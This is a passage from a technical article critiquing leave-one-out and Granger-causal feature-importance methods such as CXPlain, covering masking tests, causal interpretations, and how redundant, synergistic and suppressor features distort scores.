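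The method also gives an interval for each score. Schwab and Karlen sample a new training set of the same size from the original, with replacement, and train an explainer on it. They repeat this M times, report the median of the M scores and use the spread of the scores as the interval. To test the intervals, they compared the explainer's ranking of pixel blocks with the ranking from masking them. Wider intervals tended to accompany larger ranking errors, even with five explainers, and the relationship was stronger with a hundred. The intervals do not cover uncertainty about the model or the choice of baseline, since all the explainers share both.

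Schwab and Karlen argue that the scores are causal because a model's inputs always precede its output and nothing else influences the output. The next section examines this argument.

The main tests of CXPlain again involved masking the most important pixels and measuring the fall in log odds over 100 images. One test used 8s and 3s from MNIST, with 10% of the pixels masked, and the other used ImageNet photographs of gorillas and zebras, with 30% masked. The models classified 99.85% of the digits and 96.73% of the photographs correctly. On the digits, CXPlain performed about as well as DeepSHAP, a faster variant of SHAP for neural networks. On the photographs, it did significantly better than LIME, the best of the other methods.

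These results came from an explainer with a U-net design, originally developed for outlining objects in images. A plain network did significantly worse on the digits, so the quality of the scores depends on how well the explainer suits the data. CXPlain was about as fast as gradient methods and much faster than LIME and SHAP, although it first needed several minutes of training in addition to the N(p + 1) runs.

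Schwab and Karlen also show an image in which SHAP and LIME assign considerable importance to the wall behind a gorilla, while CXPlain assigns it mostly to the animal. They present this as a point in CXPlain's favour. But a classifier may well use the background, since gorillas and zebras tend to appear in different surroundings, and an accurate explanation should then include the wall.

### Negative and zero differences

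Both methods divide each difference by the sum of the differences. Schwab and Karlen state that the proportions lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. This is true only if no difference is negative and at least one is positive, and neither condition always holds.

Negative differences are common in single cases. If the models predict 300 with floor area and 280 without it, and the house sells for 285, the error is 15 with floor area and 5 without it, a difference of −10. Even a perfect predictor has such cases, because it is right only on average. Estimated averages can be negative too, as the previous section showed.

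The consequences depend on the total:

| Differences | Total | Proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, −1 | 8 | 0.75, 0.375, −0.125 |
| 3, −2, −0.9 | 0.1 | 30, −20, −9 |
| 1, −2, −1 | −2 | −0.5, 1, 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | undefined |

In the first row, one proportion is negative, so the KL penalty would require the logarithm of a negative number. In the second, the total is nearly zero, so the proportions become very large. The third is the most misleading, because dividing by a negative total reverses the signs. The only source that reduced the error gets a negative proportion, and the source that increased it most gets the highest proportion. The last row can occur when the model is certain of the answer whichever feature we mask, or when every source duplicates another.

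Neither paper gives a rule for these cases, so an implementation has to add one, and the choice affects the results. Replacing negative differences with zero hides that a source was harmful. Taking absolute values credits harmful sources as if they were helpful. Adding a small constant prevents division by zero, but three useless sources whose differences are all zero then each get a third of the importance.

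The explainers have a related limitation because they end in a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive proportions adding up to one. CXPlain therefore always distributes 100% of the importance among the features, so its scores cannot show that a feature was harmful or that no feature mattered.

Dividing by the total also distorts averages. Suppose the explainer cannot distinguish two houses. For the first, withholding location adds 9 to the error and withholding age adds 1, so the target proportions are 0.9 for location and 0.1 for age. For the second, the increases are 0.1 and 0.9, so the target proportions are 0.1 and 0.9. The explainer minimises its penalty by reporting the average, 0.5 for each source. This gives both houses equal weight, even though neither source made much difference for the second. Across both houses, location accounts for 9.1 of the total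 increase of 11, or 83%.

Training the explainer to predict the differences without dividing them by their total would avoid these problems. The scores would keep their sign and size, though they would no longer add up to one.

### Testing explanations by masking pixels

The main tests of CXPlain measured almost the same thing that its explainer was trained to predict. The training target for a block of pixels depends on how much the loss rises when the block is masked. Under log loss, that rise depends only on how far masking lowers the probability of the correct class. The tests measured the fall in log odds, which depends on the same probability. If we mask one block at a time with the same baseline, the two measures therefore rank the blocks of a correctly classified image in the same order. They can disagree only because the tests mask many blocks together, about 20 of the 196 for the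 digits.

The tests show that an explainer can learn to predict the effects of masking on images it has never seen, but they cannot show that these effects measure importance better than the quantities that SHAP or gradient methods compute. The test of the intervals has the same weakness, because it treats the result of masking as the true importance.

The comparison may also have put other methods at a disadvantage. SHAP and several others give negative scores to pixels that count against the model's answer, but Schwab and Karlen took absolute values to put all methods on the same scale. A pixel that is strong evidence against an 8 then counts as important, even though masking it makes the model more confident in the 8. If the rankings used these absolute values, methods with signed scores would have done worse than they should.

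A more general problem is that a model's confidence may fall simply because a masked image looks unlike anything in its training data. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) examines pixel flipping, a version of the test that masks pixels in order of importance and tracks how quickly the output falls. To separate this effect from the loss of information, the study also masked pixels chosen at random. Random masking leaves isolated specks all over the image, and some attribution methods produce similar specks while others select connected areas. The study found that both the isolation of the masked pixels and the information they contained contributed to the fall. A method can therefore score well partly because the pixels it selects disrupt the image more.

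Retraining the classifier on masked images makes them similar to its training data, but it also lets the classifier learn from the shape of the mask. If a method selects exactly the pixels that make up a gorilla, masking them leaves a gorilla-shaped hole, from which a retrained classifier can still recognise the animal. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the shape of the removed area strongly affects the results of such tests, which helps explain why different versions of the test rank the same methods differently. Their own version, ROAD, reduces the information leaked by the mask's shape and needs no retraining, which cuts computation by up to 99%.

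Researchers still test explanations by masking, but some now check whether the result depends on the baseline. *MambaLIFT* (2026) evaluates an attribution method for a recent type of image model by replacing pixels with the average colour, then repeats the test with blurred pixels and the same attributions. This guards against results that hold for only one baseline, but a method trained using masking could still have an advantage in both tests.

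### Later methods

Several researchers have applied the approach to graph neural networks, which make predictions about networks of connected items, such as molecules or bank accounts. The sources here are the connections, called edges. *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2021) deletes one edge at a time from the input of a trained model and records the rise in loss, as CXPlain does with features. It then sorts the edges by this rise, keeps the top K and trains an explainer to reproduce the selection. Sorting works with negative differences because it doesn't require dividing by a total, but the method still selects K edges when fewer than K were useful.

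Other papers use Granger's name without comparing errors. *ACGAN-GNNExplainer* (2023) also masks edges to create training examples for an explainer, but it records the change in the predicted probability regardless of the true outcome. An edge that makes the prediction worse can therefore get a high score, as the street number did in the house-price example. The paper trains an explainer because, it says, using Granger causality directly takes a lot of computation and generalises poorly. In *Detecting Fraud in Financial Networks* (2025), a "Granger causal explainer" looks for a small part of the network that leaves the classification of an account as fraudulent or honest nearly unchanged, which again concerns the model's output rather than its accuracy.

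Other work kept the trained explainer but replaced the leave-one-out targets with Shapley values. *FastSHAP* (2021) compared such an explainer with CXPlain on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. One test added pixels in order of importance and measured the average log odds of the predicted class, where higher is better. FastSHAP scored 5.36 and 5.40, against 4.02 and 4.33 for CXPlain. The other test removed the most important pixels first, so lower is better, and FastSHAP did better again, with 5.92 and 7.98 against 8.34 and 9.13. Both tests add or remove many pixels at once, which suits Shapley values because they account for combinations of features, whereas CXPlain learns from masking one block at a time. *FW-Shapley* (2025) extended the approach to weighted Shapley values, with FastSHAP as the main baseline.

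## In what sense the score is causal

The name CXPlain is short for "causal explanation". Schwab and Karlen justify the word "causal" by arguing that Granger's two assumptions, which we can rarely check for an economy or a brain, always hold for a trained model.

### The argument from Granger's assumptions

The argument has three steps:

1. A cause must come before its effect. A model computes its output from its inputs, so the inputs always come first.
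2. The available information must include everything relevant. On deterministic hardware and software, nothing except the inputs affects the output.
3. Granger's definition therefore applies, and the rise in error when we withhold an input measures how much that input caused.

The first two steps are right for most models. A language model that picks its words partly at random violates the second, unless we count the random numbers as an input. The third step doesn't follow, because the first two concern the model's output, while the error compares that output with the true outcome. The sale price of a house can depend on a bidding war that no feature records, so the inputs don't contain all the information about the price.

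An input can change the output without changing the error. Suppose a house sells for 300,000, and the model predicts 310,000 normally and 290,000 when we mask the floor area. Masking changes the output by 20,000, but the absolute error is 10,000 both times, so floor area gets a score of zero. If masking doesn't change the output, it can't change the error either. With masking, a nonzero score in a single case therefore proves that the input affected the output, but a score of zero doesn't prove that it had no effect.

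Masking supports a causal claim without Granger's definition because it is a controlled experiment. We run the same model twice and change only one input, so any difference in loss must come from that change. The result holds only for the baseline chosen to replace the input. Refitting changes the model as well as the input, so it shows how well the training procedure can do without a feature, which may differ from how the original model used it.

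When defining the score, Schwab and Karlen call it the degree to which an input causally contributed to the output, but the floor-area example contradicts this description. They are more careful in their discussion of limitations, where they write that the scores are causal only in that they measure how much an input improved the model's predictions, and that they don't indicate any causal relationship in the real world. If a model predicted rain from the number of open umbrellas, the number of open umbrellas would get a high score, but closing them would not stop the rain.

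### Claims about the world

*You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) examines models that predict where people and vehicles will move next. It gives three conditions under which better prediction reveals a cause. Every influence must take some time, which rules out two people adjusting to each other within a single time step. There must be no unobserved common causes, such as a traffic light that stops two pedestrians but isn't in the data. The predictor must also use all the statistical information in the past. The result further assumes that influences don't cancel out exactly, since the data would then show no sign of them.

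Makansi and colleagues tested three published models and their own modified version of one of them, Trajectron++. The data covered pedestrians, a Stanford campus, road traffic in Boston and Singapore, and NBA basketball. Without retraining the models, they removed a neighbour by cutting its connection to the person or vehicle whose path the model was predicting. They scored each neighbour by averaging the change in error from removing it over different sets of the other inputs, which gives a Shapley value rather than a leave-one-out score. As a control, they added a random agent from another time or scene, which could not have influenced the path.

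On the first three collections, even the most useful neighbour contributed almost nothing, about as much as a random one. In the basketball games, real neighbours contributed much more than random ones. Makansi and colleagues also removed all the neighbours at once, which gives a leave-one-out score for the whole group. The table shows the average distance between the true path and the closest of several predicted paths.

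| Data | Trajectron++ | Without neighbours | Modified version | Without neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Stanford campus | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Road traffic | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Basketball | 4.86 | 6.62 | 4.78 | 7.49 |

People do avoid each other on pavements, so the scores near zero can't mean that neighbours have no influence. As Makansi and colleagues point out, a model may not have learned to use an influence that exists. The same model designs did use neighbours' influence in basketball, so the standard datasets probably contain too few interactions to learn from.

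In basketball, the neighbours' score is 1.76 for the original model and 2.71 for the modified one. The games were the same, so the players influenced one another equally in both cases. The score therefore depends on both how strong an influence is and how well the model uses it.

### Excluding an input or randomising it

Even with an ideal predictor, the score can be a poor measure of causal strength. *Quantifying Causal Influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) shows this with a paradox that Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani had described earlier. Take two series of zeros and ones, X and Y. At every step, each copies the other's previous value. The current value of Y is therefore the same as its value two steps ago. Y's own past predicts it perfectly, so withholding X adds no error, even though Y gets all its values from X.

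Janzing and colleagues concede that this example is somewhat unfair, because no amount of observation could distinguish it from two series that don't interact. They therefore let each copy fail with a small probability, say 1%. Predictions of Y from the last value of X are then wrong 1% of the time. Predictions from Y's past alone rely on two copying steps, and are wrong when exactly one of them fails, which happens 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98% of the time. Withholding X therefore adds only 0.98 percentage points of error. As the copying becomes more reliable, Y depends more closely on X, but the score shrinks towards zero.

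They propose randomising X instead. In their version, we cut the connection from X to Y and feed the process that produces Y a random value, drawn from the overall distribution of X. The causal strength is the distance between the resulting probabilities and the real ones, measured by the KL divergence. For the copying example, their formulas give these values in bits:

| Copying errors | Score from excluding X | Strength from randomising X |
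|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.99 |

The same thing happens with continuous values. As the noise shrinks, withholding X still roughly doubles the error variance, so Geweke's log ratio stays near ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while the strength measured by randomising X grows without limit.

The two approaches differ in how they fill in the missing value. Write x′ for a possible value of X and z for the values of the other inputs. The probability of an outcome y becomes

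excluding: Σ P(y | z, x′) P(x′ | z)

randomising: Σ P(y | z, x′) P(x′),

where the sums run over all possible values x′. Excluding X still allows us to guess it from the other inputs, and if they nearly determine X, we lose almost nothing. Randomising prevents this by ignoring the other inputs. Under log loss, the rise in average loss is the leave-one-out score in the first case and the causal strength in the second. Janzing and colleagues prove that the strength is never smaller than the score, and that the two are equal when X is independent of the other inputs. For masking, this is a choice between a baseline that depends on the other inputs and one that doesn't.

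In their vaccine example, older people ask for the vaccine more often, and it also fails more often for them. Randomising would mean giving out the same number of doses by lottery. If instead every older person and no younger person were vaccinated, age would reveal who had had the vaccine, so withholding vaccination status would add no error, however well the vaccine worked.

However, in that extreme case nobody could calculate the lottery's effect from the data, because there are no unvaccinated older people in it. Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that we can't learn from observation what happens for combinations that never occur, even if we know which variables affect which. A trained model will return a prediction for such a combination, but we can't judge whether that prediction is right from the model's accuracy on real data.

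Wang and Liu (2026), in *Forecasting Is Not Attribution*, demonstrate the problem using models that forecast sales from marketing activity. In simulated data where the true influences were known, models with no map of the influences, or with a map linking everything to everything, had squared errors of around 0.004. When Wang and Liu altered these models' inputs, the responses matched the true influences no better than chance. A model given the true map had a similar error, but its responses scored 0.81 for matching the true influences, on a scale where 0 is about chance level. Randomising inputs can therefore give very different results for similarly accurate models.

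Makansi and colleagues found only a minor difference between removing basketball players and replacing them with random players from other games. But both versions mask inputs to the same trained model. Janzing and colleagues object to comparing a model with the best predictor that lacks the input, and this experiment didn't include that comparison.

Randomising an input can also reveal influence when there is nothing to predict. Suppose X is a copy of a random bit Z, and Y is the XOR of the two. Y is then always 0, so we can predict it without any inputs and every leave-one-out score is zero. Yet randomising X would make Y random too, and the causal strength is one bit. Janzing and colleagues accept this result because the connection from X is part of why Y is always 0. They add that the right measure may depend on its purpose. Excluding an input is suited to deciding whether to keep paying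 for a data source, while randomising it is more relevant to whether changing the input would change the outcome.

Neither approach gives a single source any credit when enough others carry the same information. Janzing and colleagues describe a receiver that gets several copies of a bit and outputs the majority value. With three copies, randomising any one of them doesn't change the output, because the other two still agree. Each copy therefore has a causal strength of zero, although the three together have a strength of one bit.

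### The but-for test

The usual legal test of causation is whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's act. The leave-one-out score for a single case is a graded version of this test, since it measures how much worse the prediction would have been without the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* notes that the legal question is vague until we decide what would have happened in place of the act. Masking similarly requires a baseline.

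The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. The house would still have burned if either fire had been absent, so by the test neither fire caused the damage, a conclusion that courts uniformly reject. Two sources with the same information both get a leave-one-out score of zero for the same reason.

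One legal repair counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Each fire qualifies, since it completes such a set without the other fire. Under another repair, a fire is a cause if, without it, the house would not have burned at the same time and in exactly the same way. Using log loss instead of accuracy has a similar effect. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 99% with both sources and 97% with either one alone, withholding a source doesn't change its accuracy but slightly raises its loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that describing the harm finely enough to cover every such case seems to make everything a cause of everything else.

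### Actual causation

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an influential definition of actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event. It applies the but-for test while holding some of the other circumstances fixed. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) explains it with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Her throw caused the break, yet it fails the ordinary but-for test because the bottle would have broken without it.

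The first two versions of the definition, from 2001 and 2005, allow contingencies that did not happen, such as Billy not throwing. If Billy doesn't throw, the bottle breaks only if Suzy does, so her throw counts as a cause. A further condition rules out using the same argument for Billy. But these versions also count some odd things as causes. If a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned, the antidote counts as a cause of the drinker's survival, because it would have mattered if there had been poison.

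Halpern's 2015 version only lets us hold circumstances at their actual values. An event is then a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing the event would have prevented the outcome, while we hold some set of other circumstances (possibly none) at their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

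Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Whichever facts we hold fixed, the bottle still breaks when we remove Billy's throw. The causal model must include whether each rock hit, because Suzy's and Billy's throws are indistinguishable in a model with only the two throws and the broken bottle.

Halpern's counterpart to the two fires is a forest that burns down after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, when either alone would have been enough. The older versions call each of them a cause. Under the 2015 version, the lightning and the match are each only part of a single cause, because we have to change both to save the forest. Similarly, for a predictor, we would withhold groups of sources and look for the smallest groups whose removal makes the prediction fail.

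All three versions of the definition give a yes-or-no answer, whereas the leave-one-out score is a number. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, extended the 2001 version to include a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the event makes a difference. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) therefore gives each voter a degree of 1/6, whereas changing one vote at a time would suggest that no vote mattered. If the result is 6–5, each of the winner's six voters has a degree of 1, so the degrees are not shares of a total.

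*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) applies the 2015 definition to neural networks with yes-or-no inputs. In its loan example, a network gives an applicant a risk score of 0.66, where 0.5 or more counts as high risk. Changing the applicant's high expenses lowers the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause. Removing the applicant's negative cash flow doesn't by itself make the applicant low risk, because in the causal model of the inputs it also gives the applicant unsecured exposure. If we hold unsecured exposure at its actual value, removing negative cash flow does make the applicant low risk, so negative cash flow is also a cause.

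The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so Strobel and colleagues calculate upper and lower limits on the network's output for many contingencies at once. They discard a group of contingencies if the classification can't change in any of them, and split the group if the limits are inconclusive. With three minutes per case, this method found all the minimal causes in every test with up to 28 variables, while checking each combination individually did so only up to 20. There was more than one minimal cause in 68.7% of the completed runs.

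Strobel and colleagues also examined a network that selects households on a US food-assistance programme for checks on benefit errors. When they ignored how the inputs affect one another, the median number of causes rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the causes found this way were spurious according to their causal model. Even 23 causes are a lot for a caseworker to read. The method also relies on someone supplying a correct causal model of the inputs.

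The method finds causes of the network's output, whether or not that output is right. But the user can choose which range of outputs to explain. A user who knows the true value could choose the outputs close to it, and the method would then find which inputs caused the prediction to be accurate.

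## What the score does with redundant and synergistic sources

In the but-for example, each of the two fires scores zero because they are redundant, meaning that either one supplies what the other would have added. Sources can also be synergistic, meaning that together they predict something they cannot predict separately. Redundancy lowers the leave-one-out score and synergy raises it, so a redundant pair can have exactly the same scores as a synergistic pair.

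### Two targets with the same scores

Suppose two normally distributed features, X₁ and X₂, each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The target is their sum, Y = X₁ + X₂. We use squared loss and the best possible predictors throughout.

Without either feature, the best prediction is the mean of Y, which is zero, and the error is the variance of Y:

1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8.

With both features the error is zero, so together they explain all 3.8 of Y's variance. If we withhold X₁, our best guess for it is 0.9X₂, which leaves a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. We still have X₂, so the error in Y is also 0.19. X₁ therefore has a leave-one-out score of 0.19, and by symmetry so does X₂. Either feature alone cuts the error from 3.8 to 0.19, so its standalone score is 3.61.

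Now let the target be the difference, Y = X₁ − X₂. Profit is an example, with revenue as X₁ and costs as X₂. Revenue and costs both grow with the size of a company, so neither says much about profit without the other. The variance of Y is now

1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2.

Withholding X₁ leaves the same uncertainty about X₁ as before, so its score is again 0.19. But either feature alone cuts the error only from 0.2 to 0.19, so its standalone score is 0.01.

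In both cases, the two leave-one-out scores add up to 0.38. This is 10% of what the features jointly explain when the target is their sum, and 190% when it is their difference. For any correlation ρ, the scores add up to 2(1 − ρ²), while the features jointly explain 2(1 + ρ) for the sum and 2(1 − ρ) for the difference, so the shares are 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ. The scores add up to the total only if the features are uncorrelated.

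Angelini, de Tommaso and colleagues (2009), in *Redundant variables and Granger causality*, use this comparison as a definition. They call a set of sources redundant if withholding all of them together raises the error by more than the sum of their separate scores, and synergistic if it raises the error by less. This dividing line makes sense because the two amounts are equal when the sources are independent and their effects add up. It only works for the plain difference in errors. Suppose two independent sources each contribute a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 1. The error is 1 with both sources, 2 without one and 3 without either, so the scores of 1 and 1 add up to the joint score of 2. With Geweke's log ratio, the separate scores are ln 2 ≈ 0.69 each and the joint score is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, which is less than their sum, so the sources would wrongly appear synergistic.

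The table adds two extreme cases: exact copies, where X₁ = X₂, and the XOR of two independent fair bits.

| Target | Joint total | Standalone score of each | Leave-one-out score of each | Sum of leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ + X₂, correlation 0.9 | 3.8 | 3.61 | 0.19 | 10% of total |
| X₁ − X₂, correlation 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 190% of total |
| X₁ + X₂, exact copies | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% of total |
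| XOR | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 200% of total |

In every row, the standalone score of one source and the leave-one-out score of the other add up to the total. This is because we can remove two sources one after the other: withholding X₁ costs its leave-one-out score, and then withholding X₂ costs its standalone score. Rearranging gives

leave-one-out score of X₁ = standalone score of X₁ + (total − both standalone scores).

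The bracket is the amount the pair gains or loses by being combined. It is 3.8 − 7.22 = −3.42 for the sum and 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.18 for the difference. Each source's leave-one-out score includes this whole amount, so overlap lowers both scores and synergy raises both.

The bracket shows only the balance between redundancy and synergy. Let Y be the product of X₁ and X₂, which have correlation ρ. The total is then 1 + ρ², and each leave-one-out score is 1 − ρ². When ρ is 0, the scores add up to twice the total, as with XOR. When ρ is 0.9, they add up to 0.38 out of 1.81. When ρ is about 0.58, they add up exactly to the total, even though the sources are both redundant and synergistic. Angelini and colleagues put this crossover at 0.5, which is correct if the prediction without either source is zero instead of the mean of Y.

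### Does the definition resolve combinations?

Schwab and colleagues, who introduced the Granger-causal objective in 2019, wrote that the definition "naturally resolves" cases where a combination of features improves the prediction, because both experts get equal credit. This is right for XOR alone, where each bit scores 0.25 and gets half of the importance once the scores are divided by their sum.

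The claim fails once there is another source. Suppose the target is (a XOR b) + c, where a, b and c are independent bits. The pair a and b contributes a variance of 0.25, and so does c, so they are equally valuable. But all three bits have a score of 0.25, so the pair gets two thirds of the importance. If the XOR were replaced by the parity of ten bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, those ten bits would get 10/11 of the importance while still contributing half of the variance.

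Redundancy distorts the proportions in the other direction. If the target is a + c and the model also receives an exact copy of a, both copies score zero, so c gets 100% of the importance although it accounts for half of the variance.

Dividing by the sum of the scores also makes our first two examples look the same. Each input gets a proportion of one half in both the sum and the difference examples, even though the scores add up to 10% of the total in one and 190% in the other. The definition gives both members of a pair equal credit for what they contribute together, but counts the full amount once for each member.

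### Suppressor variables

Some sources have a standalone score of zero but still reduce the error when combined with others. Statisticians have studied these sources since the 1940s and call them suppressor variables, because a model can use them to suppress noise in another source. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model that knows the patient's age can better detect an unusual reading.

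*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reduces this to two features. The target is a signal s, the first feature is s + d, where d is an unrelated disturbance, and the second feature is d itself. Subtracting the second feature from the first recovers s exactly. If s and d are independent with variance 1, the errors are:

- 0 with both features;
- 0.5 with only the first, since half of its variance is disturbance;
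- 1 with only the second, which is no better than having neither.

The leave-one-out scores are therefore 1 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second. Raising the variance of d to 9 raises the second feature's score to 0.9, so a stronger disturbance gives more credit to a feature that has no relationship with the target.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) relates this to collider bias, in which two unrelated causes become related once we know their common effect. Here d and s are unrelated, but if we know that the first feature is 5, we can infer from d being 4 that s is 1.

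Researchers disagree about whether to call such features important. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the target. Haufe and colleagues adopt the same requirement and describe mistakes that people can make without it. A doctor who sees that age has a high score may conclude that the disease depends on age. An auditor who sees a high score for a protected attribute, such as gender, may conclude that the model discriminates, when it may be removing gender's influence from its other inputs. Someone looking for ways to change an outcome may pick a feature that has no effect on it.

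These are good reasons not to read the leave-one-out score as a measure of association. But the requirement is too strict as a general definition of importance. Each bit in the XOR example is also statistically independent of the target, so neither would count as important, although the two together determine the answer. *cc-Shapley* similarly objects to scoring features one at a time, because interactions can create information that no single feature contains. And a clinic that stopped recording age would make worse predictions, which is what the score measures.

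Measuring each source only on its own can miss important ones. In *Synergy and redundancy in the Granger causal analysis of dynamical networks*, Stramaglia, Cortes and Marinazzo (2014) analysed the ten seconds before a seizure in a patient with epilepsy, using 64 electrodes on the surface of the brain and 12 contacts deeper inside. Two of the deep contacts had no Granger-causal influence on the surface when tested one at a time. When the model included all the other recordings, the same two contacts had a Granger-causal influence on both the surface and another deep region. Each acted as a suppressor for the other, so the influence of either appeared only when the model included both. Stramaglia and colleagues associate the two contacts with the origin of the seizure. This evidence comes from one patient, but it matches what the profit example predicts for two sources that are useful mainly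 in combination.

The predictor also has to be able to use the combination. With linear regression, for example, both XOR bits would have leave-one-out scores of zero.

### What a score of zero says about redundant sources

Adding more measurements of the same thing lowers each one's score, even as the whole set becomes more useful. Stramaglia and colleagues show this with a hidden signal that reaches several recorded series, each with its own noise, and later reaches the target. If the signal and all the noises have variance 1, estimating the signal from n series leaves a variance of 1/(n + 1). Withholding one series raises this to 1/n, so each series scores 1/n − 1/(n + 1).

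| Number of series | Standalone score of each | Leave-one-out score of each | Sum of leave-one-out scores | Score of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.091 | 0.909 |

A score of 0.009 is correct if we want to know whether we can do without one of the ten series. Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider showing this the basic job of an importance measure. They propose that a feature should score zero exactly when it adds no information about the target to what the other features provide. In their house-price example, the number of rooms and the surface area overlap, so it makes sense to discount both when measuring unique contributions, while the neighbourhood may deserve more credit because it adds new information.

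Verdinelli and Wasserman agree that a score of zero for a perfectly duplicated feature is technically correct. They worry that users will conclude that the prediction doesn't depend on the feature, even if its coefficient is large. They call this correlation distortion. In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) likewise accept the score for choosing which features to keep, but not for describing which ones carry the predictive signal.

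The data alone cannot show whether a prediction depends on a duplicated feature, because that depends on the particular model. If X₁ and X₂ are exact copies, the formulas X₁ + X₂, 2X₁ and 2X₂ give identical predictions. Their predictions differ only when X₁ and X₂ stop being equal. If the sensor for X₁ fails and always returns zero, the squared error rises from 0 to 1 for the first formula and to 4 for the second, while the third still predicts perfectly. Refitting without X₁ gives it a score of zero whichever formula we started with. Masking X₁ with zero in the trained model reproduces the sensor failure, so it is the better test of what a particular model relies on.

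One feature can also determine another without the reverse being true, and correlation doesn't always reveal this kind of redundancy. Du and colleagues give an example in which one feature is U, which is symmetric around zero, and the other is U². Their correlation is zero, but U determines U² exactly. If the target depends only on U², both features have a leave-one-out score of zero, because we can calculate U² from U and don't need U if we have U². The scores are zero even though U² alone is enough to make the best possible prediction, and checking for correlated features first would not have warned us because the two are uncorrelated.

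### Dropping sources and withholding groups

Dropping every source with a score near zero can greatly increase the error, because each score is measured with all the other sources still in place. With ten noisy series, the error is 1.09, of which 1 is noise in the target. A rule that drops every source with a score below 0.01 would remove all ten and raise the error to 2. With two exact copies, the same rule would raise the error from 0 to 4.

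It is safer to drop one source, recompute the scores and then decide on the next, because removing one of the two copies raises the other's score from 0 to 4. Reyero Lobo and colleagues instead assume that no feature is an exact function of the others, and suggest ensuring this beforehand by removing repeated features or choosing one to represent each group.

High scores need the same care. Both XOR bits have high scores, but keeping only one of them is as useless as keeping neither.

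If we suspect that several sources overlap, we can withhold them together. For X₁ + X₂, the pair then scores 3.8, compared with 0.19 for each feature withheld alone. When the groups are not obvious, Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one feature, repeatedly adding the feature most strongly correlated with the group, and plotting the group's score at each step. A large rise can mean that the added features contain overlapping information or that they are useful in their own right. The usual correlation measures would also fail to group U with U².

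Angelini and colleagues divide the sources into groups so that the groups' scores have the largest possible total. When the target is the sum of X₁ and X₂, merging them raises the total from 0.38 to 3.8, so the method puts them together. When the target is their difference, merging would lower the total from 0.38 to 0.2, so the method keeps them separate. *Synergetic and redundant information flow detected by unnormalized Granger causality* (2015) adds a rule for ties, which is to merge sources only if the total increases.

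Angelini and colleagues applied this method to brain recordings from 19 people with migraine who were watching flashing lights. They predicted each of seven channels from the other six and tried every possible grouping of those six. Without magnetic stimulation of the brain, the best grouping always put all six channels together, so the channels were largely redundant. After stimulation, some groups split up. The study had no control group of people without migraine, so it can't show whether the pattern is specific to migraine. In simulations, the method needed a lot of data to detect redundancy reliably.

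Trying every grouping soon becomes impractical as the number of sources grows. There are 203 ways to group six sources and 115,975 ways to group ten. Group scores also don't show how to divide the credit within a group, which users often want to know.

### Correcting for correlation

Several methods are meant to keep correlation between sources from lowering their scores. The simplest, from Verdinelli and Wasserman, divides the score by the unexplained variance. In our first two examples, this gives 0.19/0.19 = 1 for every feature, which is the squared coefficient.

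The corrected score no longer measures how much the error rises when we withhold the feature. It is also the same for the sum and the difference, so we can't use it to tell redundancy from synergy. It is undefined (0/0) for exact copies and unstable for near copies. At a correlation of 0.999, the unexplained variance is 0.002, so an error of 0.01 in the leave-one-out score shifts the corrected score by 5.

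In nonlinear models, dividing by the unexplained variance can also overcorrect. Let Y = X₁², so the target is a function of X₁ alone. The leave-one-out score of X₁ is 2(1 − ρ⁴), which falls from 2 at ρ = 0 to 0.69 at ρ = 0.9. Dividing by the unexplained variance, 1 − ρ², gives 2(1 + ρ²), which rises from 2 to 3.62 over the same range, even though Y depends on X₁ in the same way throughout.

#### Decorrelated LOCO

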